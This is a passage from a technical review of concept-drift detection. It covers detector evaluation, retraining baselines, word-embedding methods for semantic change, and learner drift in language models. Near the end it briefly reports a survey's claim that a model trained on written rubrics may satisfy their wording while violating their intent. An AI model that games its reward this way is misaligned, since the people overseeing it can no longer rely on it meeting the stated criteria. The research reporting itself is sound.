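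A detector's test results can depend heavily on its alarm threshold. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, with ten runs for each type of stream. At its default setting, Page-Hinkley raised false alarms in about 13% of runs and missed 5% of the drifts. Oda then adjusted it until it raised no false alarms on drift-free streams, but at that setting it missed every drift in the SEA streams. None of the settings Oda tried for DDM and EDDM eliminated false alarms.

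Oda's own detector estimates separately how much P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs and detected all 30 drifts, with delays of 500 to 1,650 examples. With only 40 runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

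## Whether detecting drift beats simple retraining

Researchers seldom know when a real stream drifted, so many test a detector by restarting a classifier after each alarm and taking higher accuracy as evidence that the alarms were right. But restarts at random times can raise accuracy too, and some researchers now doubt that a classifier needs a detector if it can retrain on a schedule.

### The illusion of progress

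The best-known example is the New South Wales electricity data. Its half-hourly labels record whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. These labels come in such long runs that repeating the last one is right 85% of the time. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, calculated that this method would be right only 51% of the time if the labels were independent.

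Long runs of one label also let false alarms raise accuracy. Žliobaitė describes a classifier that ignores the inputs, predicts the most common label since its last restart, and restarts whenever a random alarm goes off. If it never restarts, it always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. If it restarts after every example, it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, more frequent alarms give higher accuracy. If the labels were independent, restarting after every example would lower accuracy from 58% to 51%.

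Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, found that only six of 16 published results on this data beat repeating the last label. They proposed a score that uses this simple rule as its zero point:

κ⁺ = (accuracy − accuracy of repeating the last label) / (1 − accuracy of repeating the last label)

In Žliobaitė's tests, leveraging bagging reached 88.6% accuracy (κ⁺ = 0.22), while a classifier that restarted after DDM's alarms reached 82.7% (κ⁺ = −0.18). The stream-learning toolkit MOA now includes κ⁺, as its *Temporal dependency in classification* explains. *AIBL* (2026) still uses the electricity data to test online prediction, but reports no recovery times because nobody has marked when the drifts in that data occurred.

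In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Bifet extended the criticism to detectors by showing that a "detector" that doesn't look for change can improve a classifier's accuracy. This detector signalled drift at regular intervals and beat some leading detectors on the electricity and forest cover data, according to *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020).

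Almeida and colleagues tested random restarts of a Hoeffding tree on six real datasets. Restarting raised accuracy on the electricity, forest cover and poker data, but not on the weather, airline or parking data. The poker result is the most telling because the rules for naming a poker hand never change, yet the tree did best when it restarted about once every 25 examples. Neighbouring examples in that dataset tend to have the same label, so a tree trained on the last few examples has an advantage.

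Restarts don't always help. Artificial generators mostly produce independent examples, so a restarted model has no runs to exploit. On Aguiar and Cano's artificial streams, retraining the whole tree after each alarm lowered accuracy.

### What accuracy reveals about detection

Komorniczak measured how closely classifier accuracy follows the quality of drift detection. The main experiment used 500 artificial streams, each with between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts, and raised alarms at random instead of using a real detector. After each alarm, a new classifier replaced the old one. Komorniczak then compared the classifiers' accuracy with eight measures of detection quality.

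Accuracy was most closely related to the share of missed drifts, and fell as that share rose. But higher accuracy tended to go with more false alarms and with alarms further from any drift. Researchers who choose a detector by its accuracy may therefore choose one that raises too many alarms. When drift was gradual, several alarms for the same drift could also raise accuracy, because the classifier got newer data after each one.

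False alarms did unusually little harm in this experiment because every classifier trained on a single batch of 200 examples and then stopped learning. A false alarm only replaced one such model with another. It does more harm when it discards a model trained on 20,000 examples. The finding that accuracy is an unreliable measure of detection still holds, but how strongly accuracy is linked to false alarms will depend on how much the old model had learned.

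*McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) reports a similar pattern on real streams. Its detectors usually gave higher accuracy with settings that produced more alarms. The paper draws no strong conclusion from accuracy alone, because the true drift times are unknown.

### The window dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter and colleagues, February 2026) raises a more basic objection. A detector can only compare samples from two periods, not the distributions at two moments, and the choice of periods affects what drift it detects.

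Their example is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises gradually from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector has to split these 100 steps into two parts at some point. The table describes the two parts, assuming the mean rises at a constant rate.

| Split after step | Older part: mean (standard deviation) | Newer part: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 (1.0) | 5.5 (2.8) |
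| 50 | 2.5 (1.8) | 7.5 (1.8) |
| 90 | 4.5 (2.8) | 9.5 (1.0) |
| True distributions at steps 0 and 100 | 0 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

An early split describes the start of the drift well but the end badly, and a late split does the opposite. A split in the middle gives both parts the same shape, but they overlap by about 16%, while the true distributions at the start and end of the drift hardly overlap. Wherever the split falls, the means of the two parts differ by 5, which is half the true change.

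Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that there is usually no way to check an alarm, because real streams rarely come with a record of their drifts. Researchers often treat an improvement in accuracy as confirmation, which is a fallacy because accuracy can improve for other reasons, such as frequent retraining. For these two reasons, Gower-Winter and colleagues call drift detection ill-posed.

That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. With the creeping mean, the choice of window can distort the size and shape of the drift, but any of the three splits would still reveal a change, given enough data. If drift is defined as dependence between data and time, the stream also drifts regardless of the window. The earlier stream with concepts A, B and A is a better example of the dilemma, because a split in the middle hides its drift completely.

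Researchers can't verify drift alarms on most popular datasets, but they can on the insect streams, whose drift times are known. Outside a benchmark, an engineer can sometimes confirm an alarm by inspecting a sensor.

### The experiment on 11 streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues then compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams. They paired naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree with DDM, ADWIN, IBDD and two versions of D3, and restarted the classifier after each alarm. They also restarted both classifiers at fixed intervals, usually every 60 examples.

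The other methods included the adaptive tree and forests described earlier, and ordinary random forests, which train on a stored batch of data. One ordinary forest retrained on only the latest examples and another on all the examples so far, both without a detector. They retrained every 50 examples on most streams, every 500 on the insect streams and every 5,000 on the forest cover data.

The table shows accuracy on three of the streams. The median rank is the middle of a method's 11 ranks, where 1 is best.

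| Method | Median rank | Electricity | Insects, abrupt drift | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | 2 | 88.3% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest | 3 | 85.0% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Batch forest, all past data | 3 | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.1% |
| Batch forest, recent data | 4 | 81.9% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | 9 | 86.1% | 60.5% | 71.4% |
| Naive Bayes, fixed restarts | 12 | 86.3% | 54.2% | 73.2% |
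| Hoeffding tree, fixed restarts | 13 | 86.0% | 40.0% | 72.6% |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 14 | 82.4% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| Naive Bayes, no restarts | 17 | 76.3% | 53.6% | 69.6% |

The top four methods are all forests, and only one contains drift detectors. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it responds to drift.

The batch forests did this well even though they had to wait for their next retraining to learn from new labels, while the other forests could learn from each label as soon as it arrived. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran the Adaptive Random Forest and the Aggregated Mondrian Forest on the batch forests' schedule. The Adaptive Random Forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on the electricity data and from 89.4% to 69.7% on the forest cover data. Both streams have long runs of the same label, so much of its earlier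 lead there probably came from very recent labels. Under equal schedules, one of the two batch forests had the highest accuracy on all 11 streams.

A user would still have to choose between the two batch forests in advance. The forest that kept all its data won on eight streams, beating the other by up to 16 points, but it did worse on the electricity data and both insect streams. Knowing whether a stream has drifted would help with that choice.

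These results compare forests with much simpler classifiers, so they don't isolate the effect of a detector. A fairer test holds the classifier constant. With naive Bayes, restarting every 60 examples was more accurate than using DDM on nine of the 11 streams. With a Hoeffding tree, DDM was more accurate on seven. A tree seldom has time to grow in 60 examples, so a longer interval might have changed this result. DDM was more accurate on both insect streams with either classifier, by 7 to 21 points. Researchers deliberately created drift in those streams, but the streams also have six classes and 33 features, which makes 60 examples a very small training set.

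Gower-Winter and colleagues left every method at its default settings. This may have hurt the detectors' results, since tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors in the KDD benchmark. However, the forests also ran untuned, and someone with a new stream has no known drifts to tune a detector on. The fixed restarts had a small advantage on three streams, where the interval came from knowledge of the data, such as one month for the ozone measurements.

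*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, November 2026) offers a way to avoid choosing between recent data and all data. The tree treats arrival time as an extra feature during training. At any node where time predicts the label better than every other feature, the tree divides the examples into periods and uses a statistical test to compare each period's labels with the latest ones. It keeps only the periods that match, so old data can become useful again when a concept returns. The courier company's tree could drop its outdated island records and keep those from the mainland.

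This tree did better than most other methods on 24 streams. It never raises an alarm, but it still tests for change in each region. Its success therefore supports locating drift, and is evidence against detection only when an alarm is used to discard a whole model.

### When retraining is expensive

The batch forests need stored data and frequent retraining, which not every system can support. A detector could save money by triggering retraining only when something has changed. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested this idea in 3,933 runs with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model came into use. Most of the artificial streams had 10,000 examples, a drift in the middle and a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings.

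When the model could learn only by retraining, a fixed schedule beat ADWIN and a simple error threshold after abrupt and gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 points on the artificial data. The error threshold used up most of its budget on chance variation before the drift, and ADWIN often failed to respond to gradual drift. ADWIN and the error threshold did better than the fixed schedule only when concepts kept returning.

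This setup suits a fixed retraining schedule. With 20 retrainings in 10,000 examples, one starts every 500 examples, so the average wait after a drift is 250. That is similar to ADWIN's detection delay in the earlier calculation. If the 20 retrainings were spread over 100,000 examples, the average wait would be 2,500, and a detector that found the drift within a few hundred examples would be much more useful.

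*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives some evidence of the savings. On a stable stream, a system that retrained only after detecting drift never retrained, while a scheduled one retrained three times. When retraining was free, the drift-triggered system had higher costs than the scheduled one for two of three kinds of drift. When retraining had a cost, the drift-triggered system's costs were lower on the stable stream and for one kind of drift, and not detectably higher on any stream.

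A model that learns from every example may not need separate retraining, with or without drift detection. When Dasari let a linear model update after each label, none of 54 comparisons showed a practically important difference between retraining policies, including never retraining. These tests covered only one type of model, and labels arrived immediately.

The result fits Read's (2018) argument in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*. A reset removes outdated knowledge, but the new model has little data, so its predictions are more erratic. Larger ensembles can average out these errors, but they take more computing time as they grow. Read prefers to adjust the existing model a little after each example, which keeps whatever is still useful.

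For prediction, the case against detectors is strong when labels arrive promptly and retraining takes few resources, but weaker when drifts are rare and each retraining takes many. A detector should have to beat scheduled retraining of a good classifier, and many published comparisons don't include that test.

### Monitoring a model that keeps adapting

None of these accuracy comparisons measures whether anyone finds out that something has changed. Suppose the hospital retrains its model every month. After the new guideline, the model soon learns the lower threshold, and its accuracy returns to normal. That is enough for prediction, but a researcher who compares diagnosis rates between years needs to know about the change.

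*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on detectors leaves open what to do after an alarm. It treats retraining, alerting a person and returning to an earlier model as separate responses. In the factory with the faulty laboratory gauge, an alert would be the most useful response, because an engineer could then test the gauge. Investigating an alarm can also confirm it, and Gower-Winter and colleagues find that benchmarks lack such confirmation. They want detectors to show where and how a stream has changed, and don't call detection itself pointless.

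An error-based monitor can miss a drift when the model adapts quickly. Minato and colleagues ran CUSUM on the errors of an Adaptive Random Forest. With an alarm threshold of 25, CUSUM detected 92% of drifts that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50. The forest usually recovered from the larger drifts before enough errors accumulated to trigger an alarm.

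The choice of monitor makes a large difference. In simulated financial data with 1,080 drifts, Page-Hinkley detected none of them from the adaptive forest's errors but 913 from a non-adaptive forest's errors. ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, detected 1,063 with the adaptive forest and 959 with the other. But these streams had almost no errors before the drift. On a noisier insect stream with one gradual drift, Page-Hinkley raised seven alarms with a plain Hoeffding tree and 86 with the adaptive forest, because the forest replaced trees needlessly, which caused bursts of errors.

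Giving up adaptation to keep drift visible lowers accuracy. After the largest simulated drift, the forest that didn't adapt was about 24 points less accurate than the one that did. An operator could instead use the adaptive forest for predictions and run a frozen model beside it for the monitor. The frozen model would take extra computing time but could use the same labels.

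## Tracking changes in word meaning with embeddings

Word meanings also drift. "Broadcast" meant scattering seed before it came to mean transmitting by radio, and "awful" once meant "full of awe". Computational linguists study such changes in texts with known dates, mostly without referring to research on data streams. They have no labels for the meaning of each occurrence of a word, so they infer it from the words nearby.

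### How word vectors represent use

The inference relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup" and "drink". Skip-gram, a widely used algorithm from 2013, turns this into numbers. It learns a vector w for each word and a second vector c for the same word's role as a neighbour of other words, and it adjusts them so that

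P(c | w) ∝ exp(w · c)

A neighbour is therefore more probable when its vector has a larger dot product with the word's vector. Training raises the dot product for pairs of words that occur together and lowers it for pairs drawn at random, so words with similar neighbours end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers compare these vectors by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

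Diachronic embeddings are word vectors learned separately for different periods. It is tempting to take the vector for "broadcast" from the 1850s and from the 1950s and measure the distance between them, but the result would be meaningless. The formula depends only on dot products, and turning all the vectors by the same rotation Q leaves every dot product unchanged:

(Qw) · (Qc) = w · c

Training starts from random numbers, so the vectors from each run have an arbitrary orientation. Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018) point out in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* that even two runs on the same text produce entirely different vectors, although the similarities between words stay roughly the same. Differences in orientation can also make it hard to compare the internal representations of two versions of one model.

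### Rotating one period onto another

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, set out what became the standard method. They trained skip-gram vectors of 300 numbers on each decade of text, counting the four words on either side as neighbours. Then they looked for the rotation that brings the old vectors as close as possible to the new ones. If W_old and W_new are tables with one column per word, this rotation is

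R = the Q that minimises ‖Q · W_old − W_new‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The condition QᵀQ = I restricts Q to rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between word vectors from the old period. A less constrained transformation could fit better, but it would distort the relations the method is meant to compare.

The problem has an exact solution. Rotation doesn't change the length of any vector, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between rotated old vectors and new ones. Multiply the two tables to get M = W_new · W_oldᵀ, and use singular value decomposition to write M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains only non-negative numbers on its diagonal. The sum of dot products is then largest when

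R = U · Vᵀ

The next table shows three words embedded in two dimensions. "Seed" and "radio" keep their meanings, but the second training run happens to produce embeddings rotated 90° clockwise. For these two words, M is itself this rotation, so R = M.

| Word | Old vector | New vector | Distance before rotation | Old vector after rotation | Distance after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1.00 | (0, −1) | 0 |
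| radio | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| broadcast | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.16 | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.46 |

Without the rotation, the two stable words appear to have changed completely and "broadcast" hardly at all. After the rotation, only "broadcast" has moved.

This example used only the stable words to find R, but in practice nobody knows in advance which words are stable. If "broadcast" had been included, the rotation would have changed to about 72°. The distance for "broadcast" would have shrunk to 0.22, and "seed" and "radio" would each have appeared to move by 0.05. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, a few changed words have little effect on the rotation. But if much of the vocabulary changes at once, the rotation can partly hide the change.

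Two alternatives avoid the rotation. *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings in Lexical Semantic Change* (Kaiser, Kurtyigit and colleagues, 2021) compares them with Procrustes, which it applies after scaling all vectors to the same length and subtracting the average vector. In "vector initialization", training on the new period starts from the old period's vectors, so a word whose contexts haven't changed should stay close to where it was. In "word injection", the researcher mixes the texts of both periods but adds a period tag to each word of interest, so the old and new "broadcast" get separate vectors in a single space.

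### Comparing a word's neighbours

Similarities between words within one period don't depend on the orientation of the embedding space. In the example, with or without the rotation, the cosine similarity of "broadcast" to "seed" falls from 0.96 to 0.28, while its similarity to "radio" rises from 0.28 to 0.96.

Hamilton and colleagues tested their word vectors on 28 historical shifts in meaning that dictionaries and earlier studies had documented. For each shift, they checked whether the similarity between two words rose or fell over the decades as expected. On a huge collection of scanned books, skip-gram got the direction right every time, and the trend was statistically significant in 89% of cases. On a much smaller collection of American English, it got the direction right in 88% of cases, and the trend was significant in 50%.

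Lists of a word's nearest neighbours also help people understand how its meaning changed. Around 1900, the neighbours of "wanting" included "lacking" and "deficient", and by the 1990s they included "wanted" and "wishing". "Wanting" was among the ten words that moved furthest in English fiction over that period. Hamilton and colleagues judged that seven of the ten had genuinely changed meaning. "Romance" made the list only because some scanned books had advertisements on their covers.

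### Two proposed laws and a control experiment

Hamilton and colleagues then compared rates of change across six collections of text in English, German, French and Chinese. They proposed two laws. The "law of conformity" holds that frequent words change more slowly, and the "law of innovation" holds that words with more senses change faster, once frequency is taken into account. Both take the form of a power law:

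rate of change ∝ frequency^a · (number of senses)^b

Depending on the collection, a ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 and b from 0.08 to 0.53. A word's number of senses was approximated by measuring how seldom its neighbours also occur with one another.

A year later, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested how much of this would remain in text where no meaning could have changed. They shuffled short passages of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 between decades, so that each decade contained the same mixture. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real data and −0.747 in the shuffled data. In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variation in apparent change in the real data and 56% in the shuffled data. Adding the number of senses raised these figures only to 68% and 60%.

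The reason is sampling noise. Suppose x and y are vectors of length 1 for the same word, learned from two independent samples of the same text, and μ is their expected value. Then the expected dot product of x and y is ‖μ‖². Since each vector has length 1, ‖μ‖² plus the total variance of its coordinates also equals 1, so

expected cosine distance = 1 − ‖μ‖² = total variance

The distance is therefore positive on average even if nothing has changed, and it is larger for rare words because their vectors come from fewer examples. For example, a word might have only two possible neighbours, both equally common, and a vector that counts how often it occurs with each. If the word occurs n times in each sample, the expected distance is about 1/n, which is 0.01 for 100 occurrences and 0.0001 for 10,000. Noise alone thus produces an apparent law in which the rate of change is proportional to frequency^(−1).

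Hamilton and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They used skip-gram vectors rather than vectors compressed by singular value decomposition, in which noise makes rare words look less stable. They started each decade's training from the previous decade's result. Dubossarsky and colleagues mainly tested the compressed vectors, so their criticism applies less directly to the original analysis. However, they found a similar dependence on frequency with skip-gram vectors when they compared random samples from a single year, 1999. They concluded that frequency probably affects how fast meanings change, but only slightly.

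Shuffling text between periods serves the same purpose as the permutation test for label-free drift detectors. A researcher can also use it to test a single word, by checking whether the word's real distance between periods exceeds nearly all the distances from shuffled versions. This is slow because every shuffle requires training new vectors.

### Comparing individual uses

A single vector per period blends all of a word's senses. Language models such as BERT instead produce a separate vector for each use of a word, based on the sentence around it. The same fixed model can process texts from both periods, so all the vectors share one space and no rotation is necessary. The researcher then has two sets of vectors, A for the old uses and B for the new ones, and has to decide how to compare them. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*,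 examine four measures, all based on cosine distance:

- **Average pairwise distance (APD)** is the average distance over every pair of an old use and a new one.
- **Prototype distance (PRT)** is the distance between the average of A and the average of B.
- **Average minimum distance (AMD)** matches each use to its closest counterpart in the other period, averages these distances in each direction, and then averages the two results.
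- **Symmetric average minimum distance (SAMD)** takes equally many uses from both periods and pairs them off one to one, closest first. It is the average distance within the pairs.

APD and PRT were the usual choices, and Goworek and Dubossarsky introduced the other two. Suppose a word has two senses, all uses of the same sense have the same vector, and the vectors for the two senses are at right angles.

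| Uses in each sense, old → new | APD | PRT | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 → 90 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50 and 50 → 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 and 10 → 10 and 90 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.80 |

PRT barely detects the new sense in the first row. APD also measures how varied a word's uses are, so it gives a word that hasn't changed a higher score than one that has gained a sense. AMD can't detect that a rare sense has become the main one, since every use still has a match. But comparing its two directions helps in the first row, where all the old uses have a match among the new ones, while a tenth of the new uses have no match among the old. This suggests that the word has gained a sense.

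In tests on seven languages, SAMD agreed best with human judgements. The highest scores used vectors from XL-LEXEME, a model trained to recognise whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SAMD's rank correlation with the human judgements was 0.69 after the researchers reduced these vectors to a few dimensions, while APD and PRT both reached 0.64 on the full vectors. With ordinary multilingual models, AMD and SAMD scored around 0.40 on the full vectors and the older measures about 0.35. Goworek and Dubossarsky don't claim that one measure is best for every purpose, and they tested only words that other researchers had selected.

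None of these scores shows what a word has come to mean. Sense clustering helps by grouping similar uses of the word, treating each group as a sense, and counting the uses of each sense in each period. A researcher can then read examples from a group that has grown.

Definitions written by a language model are even easier to interpret. Goworek and Dubossarsky had Gemini 2.5 Pro write definitions of each word, about 11 per English word and four per German word, and represented each use by its distances from those definitions. AMD then reached 0.64 with XL-LEXEME, so the more readable representation lost little accuracy. A 2024 method by Fedorova and colleagues uses a language model to write a definition for each use, then compares the definitions from the two periods. With either method, a model trained mostly on modern text may leave out a sense that has died out.

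### SemEval-2020 Task 1 and its critics

Most of these comparisons rely on one benchmark, *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020). It contains texts from two periods in English, German, Latin and Swedish, with between 31 and 48 test words per language. The English texts date from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. For the three modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely related its meanings were, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses. For Latin, which has no native speakers, annotators compared each use with dictionary definitions. The annotators made about 100,000 judgements in all.

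The benchmark has two subtasks. In the first, a system has to decide whether each word gained or lost a sense. In the modern languages, a word counts as changed if some sense has at most two uses in one period's sample and at least five in the other's. In the second subtask, the system ranks the words by how much their mix of senses changed. Schlechtweg and colleagues measure this by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no sense in common. Their illustration is "cell":

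| | Chamber | Biology | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in the old sample | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Uses in the new sample | 4 | 11 | 18 |

The distance here is 0.60, and the word has also gained a sense. The two subtasks can give different results for the same word. "Eintagsfliege", German for "mayfly", neither gained nor lost a sense, but its distance is 0.66 because the more common of its two main senses became the less common one.

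The 33 teams submitted 186 systems. The best average accuracy in the first subtask was 69%, compared with 58% for always answering "no change". In the second, the best average rank correlation was 0.53. Both winners used a single vector per word and period. The best scores for systems with a separate vector for each occurrence of a word were 64% and 0.37. Schlechtweg and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the format of the data put such systems at a disadvantage. They had shuffled the sentences, which removed the wider context, and reduced each word to its dictionary form. Some systems' scores still had a correlation above 0.8 with word frequency or its change, although the organisers had paired changed words with stable ones of similar frequency.

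The ranking has since reversed. *ReFRAME or Remain* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) lists a correlation of 0.76 for XL-LEXEME on the English words, compared with 0.44 for the best 2020 system. The paper's own method, which counts the kinds of situation in which a word appears, reached 0.31. It is less accurate, but its scores can be explained. For example, "plane" appears more often in scenes of departing and selling, and less often in descriptions of parts and wholes.

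Evidence on how well chatbots detect changes in word meaning is mixed. According to *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), Periti and colleagues found in 2025 that models like BERT still detected change better than ChatGPT did when asked directly, especially over short periods. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), Aloraini and Batista-Navarro got their best overall results on slang from GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt. But on a score that counts rare senses as much as common ones, every system they tested reached only about 0.5. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these comparisons may be out of date.

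*Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026), by Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, criticizes the benchmark for treating meaning as a list of separate senses, although many changes are gradual, and for using correct answers that depend on the clustering method and thresholds. The benchmark lists no new sense for the German word "Seminar", but the researchers found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to a course. The texts also contain many errors. In the first 100 lines of the older Swedish sample, the researchers counted 212 words that the scanning software had misread. In the English sample, the phrase "without landing" counts as a use of the noun "land".

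Small word lists also make the scores imprecise. With 37 English words, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from 0.21 to 0.71. By the same calculation, XL-LEXEME's lead over the 2020 systems is probably real, but most smaller differences are not reliable. In the tests by Kaiser and colleagues, for example, the best English score without pre-training was 0.42 with vector initialization and 0.34 with Procrustes. After pre-training on the texts of both periods together, Procrustes scored higher, with 0.44 against 0.41.

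A system that does well on selected words may also still fail to find changed words by itself. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues, who applied existing methods to whole vocabularies. Many of the words that scored highest for change had appeared in texts on new topics without changing meaning.

### Changes in context and changes in reference

That result points to a limit of these methods. They measure changes in a word's contexts, which can happen separately from changes in what the word refers to. Kutuzov and colleagues give the example of "Syria", which became associated with war once the conflict there began but still refers to the same country. In Hamilton and colleagues' list, "male" ranked high with one type of vector because writers had begun to discuss gender equality, although the word's meaning had not changed.

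Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a word has acquired a new meaning or the thing it names has acquired new functions. Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt (2018), in *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, mention the telephone, which once conveyed speech and now also takes photographs and sends messages.

A change in a word's meaning is harder to detect when the words around it stay the same. When the hospital's guideline lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, the term began to cover more patients. But articles about high blood pressure would still mention salt, tablets and strokes, so the term's vector might hardly move. This resembles real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Text also contains many cases in which people applied a word but few in which they considered the word and rejected it. To find out whether the word's boundary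 has moved, a researcher would have to show people the same cases at different times and ask whether the word applies.

### Words for harm and hatred

This distinction matters most for words that carry a moral judgement. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) argues that psychologists' concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, have widened in two ways. They have spread "horizontally" to new kinds of case, as when bullying came to include behaviour at work or online, and "vertically" to milder cases.

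Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam tested this in 2019 on abstracts from psychology journals published since 1980. They used Hamilton and colleagues' method together with an older measure of how similar a word's contexts are to one another. Several concepts had broadened. "Addiction", for example, had come to include dependence on games and the internet as well as physical dependence on substances.

Such evidence is strongest for horizontal widening, which brings new neighbouring words. But if people start to describe a single rude remark as harassment, the surrounding words may still be "victim", "complaint" and "workplace". Tahmasebi and colleagues note that the older measure also can't distinguish a broader sense from an additional one, and that a different mix of genres can alter the result. Psychologists began to study the internet during this period, so some of the apparent broadening may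 come from new research topics.

Insults pose a different problem, because many of them keep their harmless sense. "Snowflake" still means a piece of snow, but it is now also a political insult. A new sense used only in a few online groups has little effect on a word's average vector, as in the first row of the table of measures, where PRT was only 0.006.

*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) presents a lexicon of 19 English words that together have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones. Starting from more than 21,000 entries in existing lists of abusive language, the researchers looked for words that had both kinds of sense and occurred both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. A language model helped with the selection, but it tended to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. At one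 stage, the researchers therefore gave it only the dictionary definitions, without the word itself.

The lexicon is too small to compare detectors precisely, and its sources differ in type as well as date. Most of the recent posts come from extremist forums, while newspaper editors largely kept insults out of print. An offensive sense could therefore look new in this data even if it was common in speech long before 1964.

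## When the learner changes instead of the world

Drift research mostly assumes that the world changes and the learner has to adapt. But after further training, a language model may judge the same cases differently even though the right answers have not changed. This is learner drift, a change in how a system classifies or represents the same inputs. It is a particular concern for value concepts such as harm, consent and honesty, which a system has to apply to act on a value.

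Here, c_t(x) is the system's judgement of a fixed case x at time t, and r_t(x) is a reference judgement of the same case, such as a human panel's verdict. For example, x might be an advertisement that calls a tiny flat "cosy", and the judgement is whether this is dishonest. Learner drift on this case means that c₁(x) differs from c₀(x), which can happen even without retraining. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, a note that clients regard "cosy" as normal sales talk could change its judgement.

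### Assumptions that stop holding

Stream learning assumes that change comes from outside the learner. Hinder and colleagues attribute drift to changes in the observed process, the environment or the sensors. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, divides the causes more finely, for instance separating changes in outside variables from changes in the process that produces the labels, but all of them still lie in the data. Language models themselves also change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models under unchanged names, that businesses fine-tune them, and that some pipelines train a model on its own filtered outputs.

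Sometimes the learner changes the world. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) gives the example of a recommender system whose suggestions shape the preferences it later learns from. If it promotes angry videos and viewers come to like them, the change in their preferences is real drift that the learner helped cause.

Stream learning also assumes that true labels become available and determine what is correct. Often nobody labels examples of a value concept, and people who do may change their standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people who had to grade language model outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. Two participants first wanted every entity in a response to be a proper noun, but after seeing more responses they decided it was enough if most were.

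A reference can also move because the mix of cases changes. In an experiment reported in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, participants counted more symptoms as mental illness when clear symptoms became rarer, including some they had excluded when clear symptoms were common. The effects were small. Labels may also become noisier while the best rule stays the same. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) points out that updating a model after such a drift can make it worse, even though the alarm was correct.

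Finally, error-based detection uses the learner's errors to detect changes in the world. Those errors are an imprecise measure even in ordinary stream learning, and with learner drift, the learner also changes during the measurement. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one way a learner could drift when its training rewards it for meeting written criteria. The text of a criterion such as "factual accuracy" stays the same, but the model may learn to satisfy its wording while violating its intent. The survey calls this "semantic drift" and acknowledges that the idea still lacks empirical validation.

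### Four combinations of system and reference

Suppose the system and the panel both judged the "cosy" advertisement to be honest at first. Either may have changed its judgement later.

| | Reference unchanged | Reference changed |
|---|---|---|
| System unchanged | both "honest": agreement | system "honest", reference "dishonest": disagreement |
| System changed | system "dishonest", reference "honest": disagreement | both "dishonest": agreement |

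With two possible labels, two judgements switch between agreement and disagreement exactly when one changes and the other does not. A new disagreement therefore shows that one of them changed, but not which one. Continued agreement doesn't show that both stayed the same, since both may have changed.

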